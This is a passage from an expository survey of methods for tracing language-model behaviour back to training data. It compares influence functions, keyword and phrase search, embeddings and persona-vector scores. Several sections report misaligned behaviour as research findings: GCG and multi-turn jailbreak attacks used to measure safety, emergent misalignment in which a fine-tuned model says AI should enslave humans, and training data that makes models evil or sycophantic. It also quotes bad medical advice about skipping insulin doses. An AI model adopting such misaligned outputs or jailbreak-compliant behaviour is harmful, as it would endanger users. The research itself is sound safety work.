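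Someone tracing an ordinary output may have no incorrect sentence whose influence scores they can subtract. For facts, existential "there", and "which" questions, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well as subtracting, but for reflexives and words like "anymore", precision was much lower without the subtraction.

### Why so few top examples state the fact

For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both halves.

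Part of the explanation is that sentences mentioning only one name are far more common. These sentences can also help cause the model's correct answers. Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts as multiple-choice questions with an average of about 32 possible answers. A model that has seen "France" very often may favour it whenever the question asks for a country, so a sentence that mentions France but not Paris can still help produce the right answer.

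The scoring method probably contributed too. All three methods in the study divide each gradient by its length, which favours short texts. Suppose that each token in a sentence adds a gradient of length 1, perpendicular to the others, and that the query's gradient points equally towards the two names in the fact. A 25-token sentence, about the average length in the Wikipedia corpus, then has a gradient of length 5. If it contains both names, its cosine with the query is √2/5, or 0.28. A four-token sentence with only one of the names has a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.35, so it ranks higher. Sindlinger and colleagues found many such fragments, for example "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sentences without a finite verb made up 22% of the top ten.

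The measure was also stricter than the filter, because it counted only sentences with both halves of the fact. The filter had removed sentences with only one name too, and some of the supposed misses were among these.

### Why filtering out facts cost so little accuracy

The small falls in accuracy on facts mentioned earlier, of 3.7 and 3.2 points, are net figures that hide larger changes in both directions.

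| Training text | Facts tested | Known before filtering | Lost after filtering | Gained after filtering | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed text | 601 | 113 | 52 | 30 | 22 |
| Wikipedia | 3,221 | 659 | 261 | 158 | 103 |

The filtered models lost 46% and 40% of the facts that the original models knew. Some of this apparently much larger effect may be noise, because each filtered model saw its training data in a different order from the original and there was only one run of each. Variation between runs should produce roughly as many gains as losses. If it produced all 30 gains in the first row, it may also have produced about 30 of the 52 losses, leaving 22 caused by filtering. If the gains had other causes, such as the removal of a competing answer, filtering may have caused all 52 losses.

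Filtering therefore removed between about a sixth and just under half of the models' factual knowledge. The rest may have depended on sentences the filter missed, on mentions of very common names (which it kept), or on the models' general tendency to give common answers.

This uncertainty also affects the precision figures for facts, because the queries were the 52 and 261 lost facts. If the model's answers on some of them changed from right to wrong by chance, removing the sentences did not cause those changes, and even a perfect attribution method would have scored poorly on those facts.

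### Speeding up and delaying an attention head

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) tested the top-ranked examples directly. It traced the training data behind individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, rather than the data behind an output.

One of their targets was the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. To measure this, Chen and colleagues gave the model random sequences of tokens that repeat, and added up how much the head raised the scores of the correct next tokens. Calling this quantity f, they scored each training text by

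score(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

This is the influence function with f in place of the query's loss. Because of the minus sign, a positive score means that training on z strengthens the head. The gradients and the Hessian cover only that head's parameters, and EK-FAC approximates the inverse Hessian.

Chen and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 14 million to 160 million parameters. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they scored every text within the part of training when the heads form. They then repeated that part of training. In some runs they ignored the gradients of the highest-ranked texts, at most 10% of the total, which has the same effect as deleting them. In others they inserted extra copies of those texts.

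Deleting the top-ranked texts delayed or weakened the heads, and adding copies made the heads form sooner. Deleting or adding the same number of random texts had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the top-ranked texts affect how the heads develop. It also partly answers a doubt raised by Grosse and colleagues, who expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits.

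However, the heads ended up about equally strong in every version. The deleted texts were needed only for the heads to form on time, although Chen and colleagues describe them as necessary. The heads still developed substantially when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts during part of training. The top 10% of texts accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, and the remaining texts were evidently enough to form the heads more slowly.

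The top-ranked texts were full of repetition, and included XML files, LaTeX, database rows and strings of meaningless characters. To test whether the repetition itself was responsible, Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 texts and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this artificial text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% by the end of the training window. The 160-million-parameter model gained more from patterns taken from the 14-million-parameter model (9.8%) than from its own (2.6%).

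These results suggest that a type of text causes the effect and that no particular document matters much. They also mean that someone who already suspected repetition could look for it with simpler methods.

Chen and colleagues then measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. It rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads. They present this as causal evidence that the heads produce the ability. But repetitive text could also improve in-context learning through other parts of the model, and they acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible. For larger models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they inspected the top-ranked texts without retraining.

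### Removing data that weakens safety

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, even if no example looks harmful. Reddy and colleagues tried to find the examples responsible. They looked for a gradient signal of emergent misalignment and also ran a remove-and-retrain test on Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of almost a million examples.

They compared the gradient of each example with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients matched best and fine-tuned four models on the rest. They then attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. They used three random seeds for each condition.

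Three comparison methods also removed 20% of the examples. The first chose them at random, and the second chose those that a language model judged least safe. The third used an earlier gradient method from He, Xia and Henderson's *What's in Your Safe Data?* (2024), which ranks examples higher if their gradients are similar to those of harmful answers and different from those of safe ones. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

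| Model | Full dataset | Random removal | Language model judge | He and colleagues' method | Reddy and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Removing the top-ranked examples worked best on every model. It also gave the lowest success rate for a second attack, which builds up to a harmful request over several turns, though by smaller margins. The models did about as well as before on most tests of general ability and did not refuse many more harmless requests, so the improvement is unlikely to come from the models becoming less capable or refusing requests indiscriminately.

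This is good evidence that the removed set contributed to the problem, but weaker evidence about individual examples. WildJailbreak is a part of Tulu 3 that includes refusals of harmful requests. The method removed 39% of its examples, about twice the average rate. One was a plain refusal to help someone share illegal pornography. Training on a refusal like that should make a model safer, so it probably ranked highly because its subject was similar to that of the unsafe answers.

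The scores also came from one small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, which was not among the four that Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned. Removing the same examples helped all four, so the method seems to find kinds of text that weaken safety in many models. It can't be estimating the leave-one-out effect in any one of them very precisely.

The effect also depends on how much data is removed. On Llama 3.2 1B, attack success fell from 38.0% to 35.0%, 33.7% and 30.3% when Reddy and colleagues removed 5%, 10% and 20% of the data, but rose to 39.0% when they removed 40%. The second fifth of the ranking apparently contained many examples that kept the model safe.

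He, Xia and Henderson had earlier done the opposite, fine-tuning on the examples chosen by gradient instead of removing them. According to Reddy and colleagues, 100 harmless-looking examples chosen this way raised attack success to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Yet in the table, removing the fifth of Tulu 3 selected by a version of their method changed little. These results are compatible. A small set of examples can produce a behaviour when a model trains on nothing else, but removing them from a large dataset makes little difference because many similar examples remain.

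Reddy and colleagues also looked for patterns in the examples they had removed. Among maths solutions that use Python, the removed examples were 1.71 times as likely to contain an error message. They call this only suggestive, because they did not retrain with just the error-message examples removed.

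## How well does searching by words or text similarity work?

A program can also search for training texts that resemble the query in words, phrases or meaning. These searches don't use the traced model's parameters, so they return the same texts for a given output whichever model produced it. They take far less computation than gradient methods and are often better at finding a passage that states a fact.

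### BM25

BM25 dates from the 1990s and is still a standard formula for keyword search. The score of a training text z for a query q is

BM25(z, q) = Σ log((N + 1)/Nₜ) · (k + 1)·f / (k·(1 − b + b·L/M) + f), summed over the words t in q

N is the number of texts in the corpus, and Nₜ is the number that contain the word t. The word t occurs f times in z, which has length L, and M is the average length of a text. The constants k and b are commonly 1.5 and 0.75. The logarithm gives rare words more weight. The fraction increases with f but stays below k + 1, and it is smaller for longer texts.

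Suppose the query is "Thimphu is the capital of Bhutan" and the corpus holds a million texts. If 100 of them contain "Thimphu", 1,000 contain "Bhutan" and 10,000 contain "capital", those words have weights of 9.2, 6.9 and 4.6. Nearly every text contains "is", "the" and "of", so their weights are close to zero.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Average length, with "Thimphu", "capital" and "Bhutan" once each | 20.7 |
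| Average length, with "Bhutan" five times and neither of the other words | 13.3 |
| Four times the average length, with all three words once each | 8.8 |
| "The Himalayan kingdom's rulers sit in its largest city" | about 0 |

The last text conveys much of the same information, but BM25 can't find it. A text of average length claiming that Thimphu is not the capital of Bhutan would score 20.7, the same as one that states the fact.

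A program can run BM25 quickly by building an index of which texts contain each word, then looking up only the words in the query. This needs no GPU or neural network.

### Searching for exact phrases

BM25 ignores word order. An exact-phrase search looks for sequences from the model's output that appear verbatim in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for the OLMo models, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases along with their training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the system searches the data from every stage of training, which comprises 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

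OLMoTrace relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the six-word corpus "to be or not to be", the sorted list is:

1. be (position 6)
2. be or not to be (position 2)
3. not to be (position 4)
4. or not to be (position 3)
5. to be (position 5)
6. to be or not to be (position 1)

The index stores only the positions: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. All occurrences of a phrase, such as "to be", are next to each other in the list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. A list of 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 halvings.

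The same search also finds the longest partial match. "Be not" does not occur in the corpus, but it would fall between the first two entries in the list. The longest part of it that does occur, counting from its first word, must be the start of one of those neighbours, and here that is "be". OLMoTrace therefore needs only one such search for each starting position in the output. It then processes the matches in five steps:

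1. Keep each matching span that is not part of a longer one. A span can't cross a full stop or a line break, or begin or end partway through a word.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each span, and keep the spans with the lowest products. These tend to be long and contain rare words. The system keeps about one span for every 20 tokens of output.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
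4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's output together as the query.

In a test on 98 conversations, finding the spans and retrieving the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds for an output of 458 tokens. The machine had 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and 40 TB of solid-state disk, but no GPU. A gradient pass over a corpus of this size would take years on one chip.

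Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judge whether the documents were relevant. It rated 63% of the documents ranked first as relevant, and 55% of those in the top five. A document counted as relevant if it was on the same topic as the conversation, so these figures don't measure whether the documents affected the model.

### Text embeddings

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. Developers usually train it on pairs of matching texts, such as questions and answers, until matching texts have closer vectors than unrelated texts do. To search a corpus, a program computes a vector for every training text once, then ranks the texts by cosine similarity to the query's vector. This can find the paraphrase about the Himalayan kingdom that BM25 misses.

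Indexing takes one forward pass per text through the embedding model, which can be much smaller than the model under investigation. Gecko, an embedding model from Google, produces 768 numbers per text. At four bytes per number, a Gecko index of the 365 million passages TrackStar searched would take up about 1.1 TB, compared with 87 TB for TrackStar's gradients.

The hidden-state similarity method described earlier also compares vectors, but the vectors come from the traced model itself. The two methods are easy to confuse because researchers call both embedding methods.

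### BM25 against TracIn in 2022

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first quantitative benchmark for tracing facts. They fine-tuned mT5, a language model with 580 million parameters, on about 1.6 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, each with a name hidden for the model to fill in. The queries were facts the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards. For each query, the correct results were the training sentences that expressed the fact. This gives some reason to think those sentences, as a group, taught the model the fact.

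Akyürek and colleagues did not run TracIn on the whole dataset because it took about 15 minutes per query on GPUs even with a short list of candidates. The list for each query contained all the correct examples, BM25's top 100, 100 others with the same answer and 100 random ones. Leaving out most of the wrong examples could only help TracIn and hidden-state similarity, and it did not change BM25's score. The researchers also chose the best layers for the other two methods but left BM25 at its default settings.

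They then repeated the experiment with invented facts. They gave each of 5,000 made-up entities four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and worded each relation in two ways, so a query often shared few words with the training examples that stated the same fact. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 if a correct sentence always ranks first.

| Method | Real facts, fine-tuning checkpoints | Real facts, pretraining checkpoints | Invented facts |
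|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.877 |
| TracIn | 0.486 | 0.624 | 1.000 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.996 |
| TracIn and hidden states combined | 0.585 | 0.677 | 1.000 |

On real facts, BM25 put a correct sentence first more reliably than any other method. But at its best, the combined method placed 61.7% of all correct sentences in the top ten, slightly more than BM25's 60.9%. On invented facts, both neural methods did better than BM25. Of BM25's top ten results, 52% were correct, compared with 99.5% for TracIn, although TracIn again had the advantage of a short list.

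TracIn did better on real facts when it used checkpoints from pretraining, saved before the fine-tuning that taught the model those facts. Akyürek and colleagues suspect saturation, meaning that the model had already partly learned many of the facts, so fine-tuning gave only a weak gradient signal. But the result also suggests that TracIn was partly measuring how similar the texts were, because the earlier checkpoints can't reflect what the model learned later. Hidden-state similarity worked best at the embedding layer, which comes before most of the model's processing, and Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the method's success came from matching words.

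These results apply to one fairly small model and to gradient methods as they stood in 2022, before TrackStar's corrections.

### BM25 against TrackStar

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 and Gecko on 5,415 facts, without first narrowing the list of candidates. They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, then the full pretraining corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model. For the pretraining corpus, they used another language model to label whether each passage supported the fact. A manual check found that the label was wrong for 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected.

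MRR shows whether a method finds passages that state the fact, while the tail-patch test shows whether one more training step on a passage makes the correct answer more likely. Chang and colleagues ran the tail-patch test separately on each of the top ten passages, starting from the same finished model each time, and averaged the results.

| Texts searched | Method | MRR | Tail-patch rise |
|---|---|---|---|
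| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | 0.52% |
| Pretraining corpus | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Pretraining corpus | Gecko | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| Pretraining corpus | TrackStar | 0.338 | 2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. TrackStar's passages also had a larger effect than sentences known to state the fact. Rewording the prompts did not change this pattern.

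The tail-patch test favours gradient methods, though, because the effect of a single training step is close to what TrackStar calculates. The test also measures how extra training on a passage changes a finished model, not how the model would have turned out without that passage. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, training on it again may have little effect.

Part of TrackStar's lead over sentences that state the fact comes from facts the model had already learned. For facts the model already got right, TrackStar's sentences raised the probability by 0.69%, and sentences labelled as stating the fact raised it by 0.32%. For facts it got wrong, the figures were proportionally much closer, at 1.42% and 1.10%. BM25 was less than half as effective as TrackStar in both cases, partly because an average of only 2.5 Wikipedia sentences per fact were labelled as stating it,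 so most of BM25's top ten had to be other sentences. When only the top result for each query was counted, BM25 reached 0.81%, close to the 0.89% for labelled sentences but well below TrackStar's 1.90%.

### Why the two rankings differ

A passage can make an answer more likely without stating it. When the query was that the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema spoke Dutch, TrackStar's top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. When the query was that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage was about Gerlaw City, named after Robert Gerlaw. This passage also describes a place named after a person, but it mentions neither Disneyland nor Walt Disney.

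Other passages may affect what the model predicts from a name. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, an American professor with Ethiopian connections. Even without information about Shumye, a model could predict an Ethiopian city from his name. For moderately common facts, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched a name in it.

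Some of the difference is noise. For the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, TrackStar's top passage was about a comedy podcast. TrackStar also sometimes ranked long, repetitive passages highly, perhaps because many weak similarities added up. BM25 limits the effect of repetition and gives a score of zero to any passage that shares no words with the query. Because of this noise, and because Chang and colleagues did not remove the passages and retrain, these examples are weak evidence that TrackStar finds indirect causes.

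Chang and colleagues also report that the two kinds of result become more alike as models improve. TrackStar's MRR rose with both model size and the amount of training. They suggest that better models depend more on passages that state the fact. Another explanation is that better models have clearer gradients for individual facts, which would make TrackStar more accurate even if the models depended on the same passages as before. The two kinds of result still differ greatly for the largest model, as the table shows.

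### Where matching words fails

The experiment with invented facts showed that keyword search works less well when the wording varies. Exact-phrase search is even more sensitive, because changing one word breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its MRR was between 0.30 and 0.45 lower than that of a competing method, HST, because the new names split each long match into short pieces that occur in many files.

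A trait such as flattery is harder still, because it has no distinctive vocabulary. If the query is "What a brilliant question!", BM25 will retrieve texts containing "brilliant" and "question", which could include an article about an exam. It will miss a reply that praises someone's dull poem in other words.

Text matching also has trouble with moral judgements. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning before the decision, 12% were in its explanation, and only about 1% were in the decision itself. The decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, so its share would be small anyway. Even a perfect match for a verdict like "acceptable" would not identify its source, because the word occurs in so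 many documents.

Prompt templates can also skew the results of a keyword search. Many of Chang and colleagues' queries contained the words "is located in the following country". If "located" and "country" each occur in 2% of the texts and "following" in 5%, their BM25 weights add up to 10.8. A name that occurs in one text in 20,000 has a weight of 9.9, so a text with all three template words can outrank one that contains only the name. BM25 gives almost no weight to a template that appears in every training text, but it doesn't reduce the weight of one that appears only in the queries. TrackStar's mixed curvature matrix addresses this problem for gradients. BM25 still did well on these queries, so templates evidently matter less when the correct passage shares several words with the query.

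### FakeWiki

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, introduced a benchmark, FakeWiki, that makes it harder to find a source by matching words. It consists of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and things, all written by language models. Each article comes with three kinds of variant:

- Paraphrases state the same facts in different words.
- Retro-generated texts place the facts needed for the test questions in a new context.
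- Anti-documents keep the topic, the names and much of the wording, but remove or change the facts that answer the questions.

Li and colleagues trained nine language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and their variants. They asked the models five short questions per article, first in plain form and then in four altered forms, and tested how well each method found the source of each response. The table gives the share of cases in which a correct article or variant appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models. For the text-search column, they picked the best of eleven methods separately for each model and question form.

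| Form of the question | Best text search | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Content words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrapped in a role-play scenario | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |

Li and colleagues trained ScoringModel, a small neural network, to match responses to their sources. Depending on the model under test, it could use text embeddings, the model's activations or both. Its training data included anti-documents as examples of wrong answers. It did better than text search on every form of question, but they trained it on thousands of responses with known sources, which someone investigating an ordinary model would not have.

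The choice of text to search with made a large difference. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one embedding method found the source of 28.9% of the responses to plain questions when it searched with both the question and the response, but only 3.7% with the response alone. A short answer gives a search very little to match. When the content words of the question were replaced with unrelated ones, the response alone did better (35.7% against 9.5% with both).

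FakeWiki does not show how well BM25 would do, because the only pure word-matching method in the comparison was MinHash. MinHash estimates what fraction of the short word sequences in either text occurs in both. It found the source at most 0.5% of the time, about as often as picking ten articles at random would. This is to be expected, because a ten-word answer copied from a 500-word article shares only about 2% of the sequences. BM25 doesn't have this problem because it counts only the words in the query. The comparison also left out gradient methods, so it can't show whether they would do better on the altered questions.

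### Is a matching phrase an attribution?

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Chang and colleagues use "attribution" for finding passages that state a fact and "influence" for finding passages that affect the model. *TRAK* (2023) defines fact tracing as identifying the examples that cause a model to generate a fact, but the benchmark it adopts from Akyürek and colleagues counts a sentence as correct if it expresses the fact. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank in their system is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation".

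Liu and colleagues also say explicitly that the documents OLMoTrace retrieves "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect on the LM output", and that they aren't citations or supporting evidence. Yet they justify the search by the heuristic that texts with the same wording are likely to be influential, and they present examples in which OLMoTrace traces the model's arithmetic to its training data. These positions are compatible only if a match is a reason to investigate a document's influence, not proof of it.

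One OLMoTrace example shows why text matches need to be interpreted cautiously. OLMo solved a competition problem that involved counting the ways to choose four things from ten, and OLMoTrace found the same line of working in the fine-tuning data. The model may have memorised that line, but the match would be likely even if it had learned the method from other examples, because anyone who does this calculation correctly in standard notation will write almost the same thing.

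A long, unusual sentence that occurs only on one obscure blog is much stronger evidence. Coincidence is unlikely, so the model probably learned the sentence from that blog or a copy of it. Phrase matches might therefore be useful for dividing payments among writers when nobody outside the company can examine the model, since the alternatives may be to pay everyone equally or pay nothing. But a match doesn't measure how much the blog contributed to the rest of the output.

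When a phrase is common, a text match is weak evidence that a particular document led the model to produce it. If the phrase occurs thousands of times in the training data, deleting the ten documents that OLMoTrace shows and retraining would probably leave the model just as likely to produce it.

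## Can a probe find the training examples behind a trait?

A probe is a direction in a model's activation space that represents a trait, such as malice or flattery. A program can score a training example by measuring how far its activation lies along that direction, which takes one forward pass and no gradients. This works well for examples that openly display the trait, but less well when the training data looks nothing like the behaviour it produces. That can happen in emergent misalignment, which researchers try to trace in most experiments on probes.

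### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in general. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other datasets.

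Keyword search is little help here, because a database query with a security hole shares almost no words with an answer about enslaving humanity. An example's context also matters. When Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but had the user explicitly ask for security holes, for instance for educational purposes, the models did not become broadly misaligned. A good attribution method should therefore give the same code a high score when the user didn't ask for security holes and a low score when they did.

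### Building a direction from contrasting answers

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, the best-known directions of this kind, in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, and Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Write five instructions that ask for the trait and five that ask for its opposite. For "evil", one instruction asks the model to focus on harming people.
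2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under each instruction.
3. Have a second language model rate every answer from 0 to 100, once for the intended trait and once for coherence. Keep only the answers that reach 50 on both.
4. Record the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of each answer. Average them over all the answers that show the trait, do the same for the opposite answers, and subtract the second average from the first.

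Suppose a model has only two activation values, and the evil answers average (4, 2) while the harmless ones average (1, 2). The difference is (3, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. The second value might reflect the topic, or that the answers are in English. It cancels because both sets answer the same questions.

Researchers usually check a persona vector by steering, which means adding it to the activations while the model writes and seeing whether the trait becomes stronger. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors built after only 0.22% of OLMo 3's pretraining could already steer the finished chat model, but these earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. If activations varied equally in all directions, scores along two such vectors would have a correlation of about 0.3. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector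 will rank training examples correctly.

A persona vector also may not isolate its trait. Wu and Henriksson steered a 4-billion-parameter model towards the opposites of seven traits while it answered school exam questions. The quality of its answers fell for all seven, even when they steered it towards being "factual". Either the vectors contained more than the traits they were named after, or the steering was strong enough to disrupt the model regardless of direction.

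### Two cheap scores

Let a(x, y) be the activation for a training prompt x with its training answer y, and let y′ be the answer that the model itself gives to x before fine-tuning. With a trait direction v, the two scores are

vector filter = v · a(x, y)

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

The table works through two examples with the direction (1, 0).

| | Training answer | Model's own answer | Vector filter | Projection difference |
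|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | (3, 1) | (2.9, 0.5) | 3 | 0.1 |
| Answer B | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 |

The vector filter ranks answer A first, and the projection difference ranks answer B first. A might be a villain's speech that the user asked for. It displays the trait strongly, but the model would have written nearly the same speech, so training on it changes the model little along this direction. B might be mildly bad advice in reply to a sincere question. It displays the trait less, but the model's own answer would have been much kinder, so training on it changes the model more.

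The projection difference could also explain the result with the two kinds of coding request. A model explicitly asked for a security hole will probably write one, so the training answer hardly differs from its own. Given an ordinary request, the model writes safe code, which differs from the insecure training answer.

Fine-tuning moves a model away from its own answers and towards the training answers, so the projection difference should better predict what the model will learn. But it takes longer to compute, because the model has to write an answer to every training prompt, one token at a time. The score also depends on which answer the model happens to give. If the model's answers to B's prompt ranged from −2 to 0 along the direction, B's score would range from 3 down to 1.

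A developer can compute both scores using only the model from before fine-tuning, and so can screen data before training. They resemble the hidden-state similarity described earlier, except that they compare a training example with a trait direction instead of with one query's hidden state.

### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine a trait direction with an influence function. Concept Influence replaces the loss on a query q with the activation of the direction, f(q) = v · a(q):

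score(z) = −∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The score estimates how much giving the training example z more weight would raise the activation along v when the model processes q. Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, but including it means that a positive score indicates that z strengthens the trait, as in the study of attention heads described earlier.

Concept Influence still needs query texts. Kowal and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's answers that another language model had rated as showing the trait most strongly. In most experiments they averaged the gradients over the top five answers. The direction is meant to separate the trait from everything else in an answer. An evil answer about buying a weapon may also mention privacy law and customer statistics, and an ordinary influence function traces the sources of those too. The direction can be a persona vector, another probe or a feature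 from a sparse autoencoder.

### Reducing Concept Influence to the cheap scores

Kowal and colleagues also derive both low-compute scores from Concept Influence. They treat each text as having a single activation vector and use the Jacobian J, the matrix of how each activation at the chosen layer changes with each parameter. By the chain rule, the gradient of the activation of direction v on the query q is J(q)ᵀv. The gradient of the training loss on example z is J(z)ᵀg, where g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the activations. Both expressions cover only the parameters up to the chosen layer, and later parameters can't affect the activations there.

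| Step | Resulting score | What the step discards |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Influence | −vᵀ J(q) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ g | – |
| Replace H with the identity matrix | −vᵀ J(q) J(z)ᵀ g | The Hessian |
| Replace J(q) J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix | −v · g | The Jacobians, and with them the query text |
| Replace −g with a difference in activations | v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)] | The gradient of the training loss |
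| Drop the second activation | v · a(x, y) | The model's own answer |

Leaving out the Hessian may do little harm in a short fine-tuning run. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) removed examples from sets of bad advice and retrained a model without them. Removing examples ranked by gradient similarity, which ignores the Hessian, changed the model's behaviour almost as much as removing those ranked by EK-FAC.

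Leaving out the Jacobians requires a much bigger assumption, that whatever the model learns from one text carries over completely to every other text. The product of the Jacobians describes how a change that the model learns from z carries over to q. Suppose training on an example would push the activation on its own text by 2 along the trait direction, but only a hundredth of that push carries over to the query. The effect on the query is then 0.02, but the simplified score is 2, the same as if the whole push carried over. The simplified score therefore can't identify the examples whose effects do carry over. This is a problem for studying emergent misalignment, where the puzzle is why training on insecure code changes answers to unrelated questions.

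The next replacement is also rough. The vector −g is the change in activation that would reduce the loss on the training answer fastest. Kowal and colleagues reason that it should point from the activation for the model's own answer towards the activation for the training answer. However, g comes from processing one text, while the difference between those activations depends on two. Dropping the model's own answer then gives the vector filter, and this step alone reverses the ranking of A and B.

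Kowal and colleagues call the faster scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence. But the derivation doesn't bound their error, so the case for using them depends on experiments.

### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each with equal numbers of benign and bad examples:

- Opinions, where the bad answers contain strong biases and invented statistics.
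- Medical advice, where one bad answer tells a person with diabetes to try skipping every third dose of insulin.
- Code, where the bad answers contain security holes.
- Solutions to GSM8K problems, a set of grade-school maths questions, where the bad answers contain mistakes.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for one pass over each dataset. They ranked the examples with the vector filter, projection difference, Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions. The last two used EK-FAC. They then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples and retrained the models. A language model scored the new models' answers from 0 to 100 for how "evil" or sycophantic they were.

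Removing the highest-ranked examples generally reduced the trait, and training on only the top 10% or 20% could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, *Concept Influence* reports an evil score of about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on a selected subset.

For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The scores that take less compute did better than ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the bad answers resemble the evil answers that define the direction. They did much worse on the maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples and the projection difference was less reliable than the gradient methods.

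One of these maths problems says that Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. The bad answer doubles 48 instead of halving it, giving 144 instead of 72. The answer doesn't sound malicious, so its activation may not lie along the evil direction at all. If training on it still makes the model more evil, the effect must come from how a change learned on a maths problem carries over to other questions. The low-compute scores lose this information because they leave out the Jacobians.

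For sycophancy, by contrast, the projection difference did best on Qwen for opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, scoring about 5%. Subtracting the model's own answer separates examples that would increase the trait from those that only match what it already does, as with answers A and B.

On Llama, all three methods that use a direction did better than ordinary influence functions for both traits. The vector filter did particularly well at finding the opinions and medical advice that made the model sycophantic. But fine-tuning on insecure code did not make Llama misaligned, so that dataset can't show which method traces misalignment best.

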